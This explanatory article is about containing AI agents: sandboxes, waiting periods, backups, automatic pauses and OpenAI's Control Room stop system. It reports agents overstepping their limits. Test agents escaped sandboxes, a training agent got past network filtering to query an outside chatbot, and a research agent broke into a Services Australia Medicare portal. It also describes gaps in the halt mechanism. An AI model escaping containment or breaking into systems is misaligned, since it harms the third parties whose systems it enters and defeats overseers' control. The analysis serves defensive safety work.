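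An agent can escape a sandbox by finding a gap in it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. Agents that run longer are harder to contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each escape attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of escaping at least once.

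OpenAI looks for gaps by having teams of its own models try to escape, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Even a secure sandbox can mislead reviewers if it differs from the live system. For example, a script that runs smoothly on 100 test customers may freeze a live database with a million.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period puts a gap between an agent's decision and its effect, during which anyone who spots a problem can cancel the action. If the wait is shorter than the stopping time, the formula becomes:

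harm ≈ actions per second × share harmful × harm per action × (stopping time − wait)

If the wait is longer than people take to stop the agent and cancel its pending actions, they can cancel all the harmful ones. Suppose a faulty agent schedules $2,000 of wrong payments an hour, and each payment waits 24 hours. If staff stop the agent and cancel its pending payments after 20 hours, the company loses nothing. If they take 30 hours, the payments from the first six hours have gone out, and the company loses $12,000 instead of the $60,000 it would have lost without the delay.

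Unlike an approval gate, a waiting period lets the action go ahead if nobody responds. Reviewers therefore don't face a longer queue as agents do more, but the wait helps only if a person or program flags a problem in time. A 24-hour wait that starts on Friday evening may end before anyone returns to work.

If each delay lasts 24 hours, a task with three delayed steps in a row takes three days longer, although the agent can work on something else in the meantime. Most companies could accept such delays only for the few actions that nobody can undo. If agents can skip the wait by marking a step as urgent, a mistaken agent can skip it too.

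Deletions are an exception because the wait need not slow anyone down if the system hides a file immediately and erases it 30 days later.

### Backups and undo

PocketOS recovered its data after the nine-second deletion only because its hosting company kept separate disaster backups. Restoring the data took about an hour, but the outage lasted 30 hours. A company that knows where its separate backups are and has practised restoring from them should recover faster.

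Restoring a backup removes every change made since the copy, including legitimate ones. A company that backs up every six hours loses three hours of changes on average, and six at most, when it restores the latest copy. If staff discover an agent's mistakes after a week, they may have to choose between a clean database without that week's orders and a current one with the errors. A log of every change can let them reverse only the agent's changes, unless later work depends on them.

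Backups barely slow agents down, but they are useless if the agent can delete them. They also expire, so if a company keeps copies for 30 days and an agent has been corrupting records for two months, every copy contains errors. Backups also can't retrieve a file that an agent has sent to a stranger.

### Automatic pauses

Automatic pauses, like circuit breakers in markets, work best when an agent's normal activity would never cross the threshold. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's system pauses a frontier research job if the model reaches the internet. Since OpenAI trains these models without live internet access, a single connection shows that something has gone wrong.

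Less obvious signs need investigation. In August, OpenAI said that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. When the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This rule means staff can't use uncertainty about an alert as a reason to continue, but false alarms can interrupt a lot of useful work. Pausing 10,000 agents for half an hour loses 5,000 agent hours. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

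Automatic pauses can also fail. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

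Stopping the run took about 162 minutes, only 12 of which were spent noticing the problem. Staff may have lost time because they expected the run to stop by itself. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

### Halting within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. One of these safeguards is Control Room, a stop control that tracks the company's research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene".

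凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job that needs to stop. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. To avoid looking up permissions every time, this software keeps a temporary copy of recent ones, which can be up to 35 seconds out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

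If 10,000 agents each took one action a second and kept running for 35 seconds after someone decided to stop them, they would take 350,000 actions in that time. If 1% were harmful, that would be 3,500 harmful actions. Most current agents are much slower. At one action every 30 seconds, the same number of agents would take about 11,700 actions, about 117 of them harmful.

| Interval | Length | Actions by 10,000 agents at one a second |
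|---|---|---|
| Halt order to end of output, at most | 35 seconds | 350,000 |
| First outside question to alert, 20 September | 12 minutes | 7.2 million |
| Alert to manual stop, 20 September | 2.5 hours | 90 million |

If staff had ordered a halt when they acknowledged the September alert, and the halt had taken 35 seconds to complete, the run would have ended less than 16 minutes after the first outside question.

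Blocking a model's output prevents the agent from choosing another step, but it may not end a command that is already running. If the agent has started a script to delete a million files, the script can finish without more output from the model. A company therefore also needs a way to cancel running commands and withdraw the agent's credentials.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An agent therefore can't keep running by disabling the control. But a fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, including jobs that are behaving normally.

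This design depends on every request passing through software that OpenAI controls. 凤凰网 notes that the company's public services use separate shutdown tools. American lawmakers want stop controls to cover more systems. Stan describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them. A legal power to order a shutdown also doesn't help anyone detect when one is needed.

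### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. The dates below come from Information Age.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
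| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach, about 133,000 times as long as a 35-second halt. The agent's research had presumably ended long before August, so there was probably nothing left to halt by then. OpenAI found the breach by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

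The delay mattered mainly because Services Australia couldn't fix a vulnerability it didn't know about, and another attacker could have used it in the meantime. OpenAI then waited another 29 days to report the breach. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours until a daily check.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, deleted data or kept its access. The direct harm was therefore probably small, but not because anyone stopped the agent quickly. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it responded.

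OpenAI was also late to notice another case. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the company took a week to notice the Hugging Face intrusion. By then, the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

OpenAI now monitors all activity by its frontier research models, and the September alert took 12 minutes instead of weeks. But monitoring only helps if the monitors flag the behaviour as suspicious. Blocking internet access would have prevented the Medicare breach even if no monitor had flagged the agent's behaviour, as long as the block held.

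### Matching agents to reviewers

A company can also slow its agents down to a pace that its reviewers can handle. The highest sustainable rate is:

actions per hour = reviewers × target load ÷ (share reviewed × hours per review)

Suppose 5% of actions are reviewed, each review takes two minutes, and the only reviewer is kept busy 80% of the time to keep waits short. That reviewer can complete 24 reviews an hour, which limits the agents to 480 actions an hour. If the agents could otherwise take 12,000, they would run at 4% of their potential speed.

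Software can enforce this by monitoring the review queue. If it stops agents from starting new tasks once 15 requests are waiting, and each takes two minutes to review, a new request should wait about half an hour. Tasks that haven't started can't do any harm, but the queue may need some room for requests from tasks already under way.

A manager under pressure to produce more can double the permitted rate of agent actions by deciding that each review needs only one minute instead of two, which is easier than hiring another reviewer.

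### A ban on large swarms

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, argues that governments should outlaw large "swarms", or groups of agents working together. He thinks agents need a human in the loop and that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". His figure is plausible for close supervision, since the earlier fan-out calculations gave between one and ten agents per person.

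Banning parallel agents would reduce the amount of work agents do, but could make tasks much slower. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Because they worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents has the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

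If that pattern held up to 10,000 agents, replacing them with ten would make a one-day job take 27 to 125 days. But the ten agents would do only 270 to 1,250 agent-days of work instead of 10,000, so the ban would cut the total output to review by at least 87% and spread it over a longer period.

The number of agents is still a poor measure of danger. Ten agents that each take one action a second take 36,000 actions an hour, 60 times as many as the earlier fleet of 200. PocketOS lost its database because of one agent. But 10,000 agents searching for a mathematical proof in a secure sandbox may leave people only one proof to check.

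A ban would also need to define a swarm. A company could split 10,000 agents into more than 1,000 groups of nine and let the groups exchange results through shared files. Regulators could instead limit the total actions an organisation's agents perform on outside systems, although they would need access to its records to enforce the limit. Davenport's number would be easier to explain and probably easier to check, but it would prohibit some fairly safe work and allow some dangerous work.

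### The pressure to keep going

A company that slows its agents loses time immediately, while its competitors may carry on. OpenAI's August measures included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market.

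According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now argues for shared rules because a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The company's own pauses show that a lab can slow down despite competition, but they are weak evidence that a company would do so before anything went wrong. The August pause came after the Hugging Face breach, and the September pause came after another escape.

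Ordinary businesses face a similar problem on a smaller scale. If two firms offer the same service and only one makes customers wait for a person to check refunds, the slower firm may lose customers long before the faster one has a serious failure. An industry-wide rule would remove this disadvantage, but only between firms that have to follow it.

### When waiting does more harm

Slowing agents can cause harm when the danger comes from somebody else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI can help defenders detect intrusions and respond to attacks at a previously impossible scale, but can also help attackers steal credentials and work faster. Attackers don't have to follow the defender's approval process. If an intruder is copying 1,000 customer records a minute, and the defender's agent must wait ten minutes for permission to disconnect the affected server,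 the intruder copies another 10,000 records in that time.

Here the harm formula applies to the attacker's actions and the defending agent is the stop control, which is a good reason to let the agent act first when its action is easy to reverse. Disconnecting a server by mistake may interrupt a service for a few minutes, but a person can reconnect it. That reason doesn't extend to wiping the server, because wiping could destroy customer data and evidence of the attack, and disconnecting the server has already stopped the copying.

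A defending agent also needs limits, since it may have more power over a company's systems than any other agent. A company could let it disconnect up to 20 computers an hour without permission and require a person's approval for more. But a fast attack could then spread to hundreds of computers before anyone approved more disconnections, so the company would have to decide in advance whether that would be worse than the agent shutting down the whole network by mistake.
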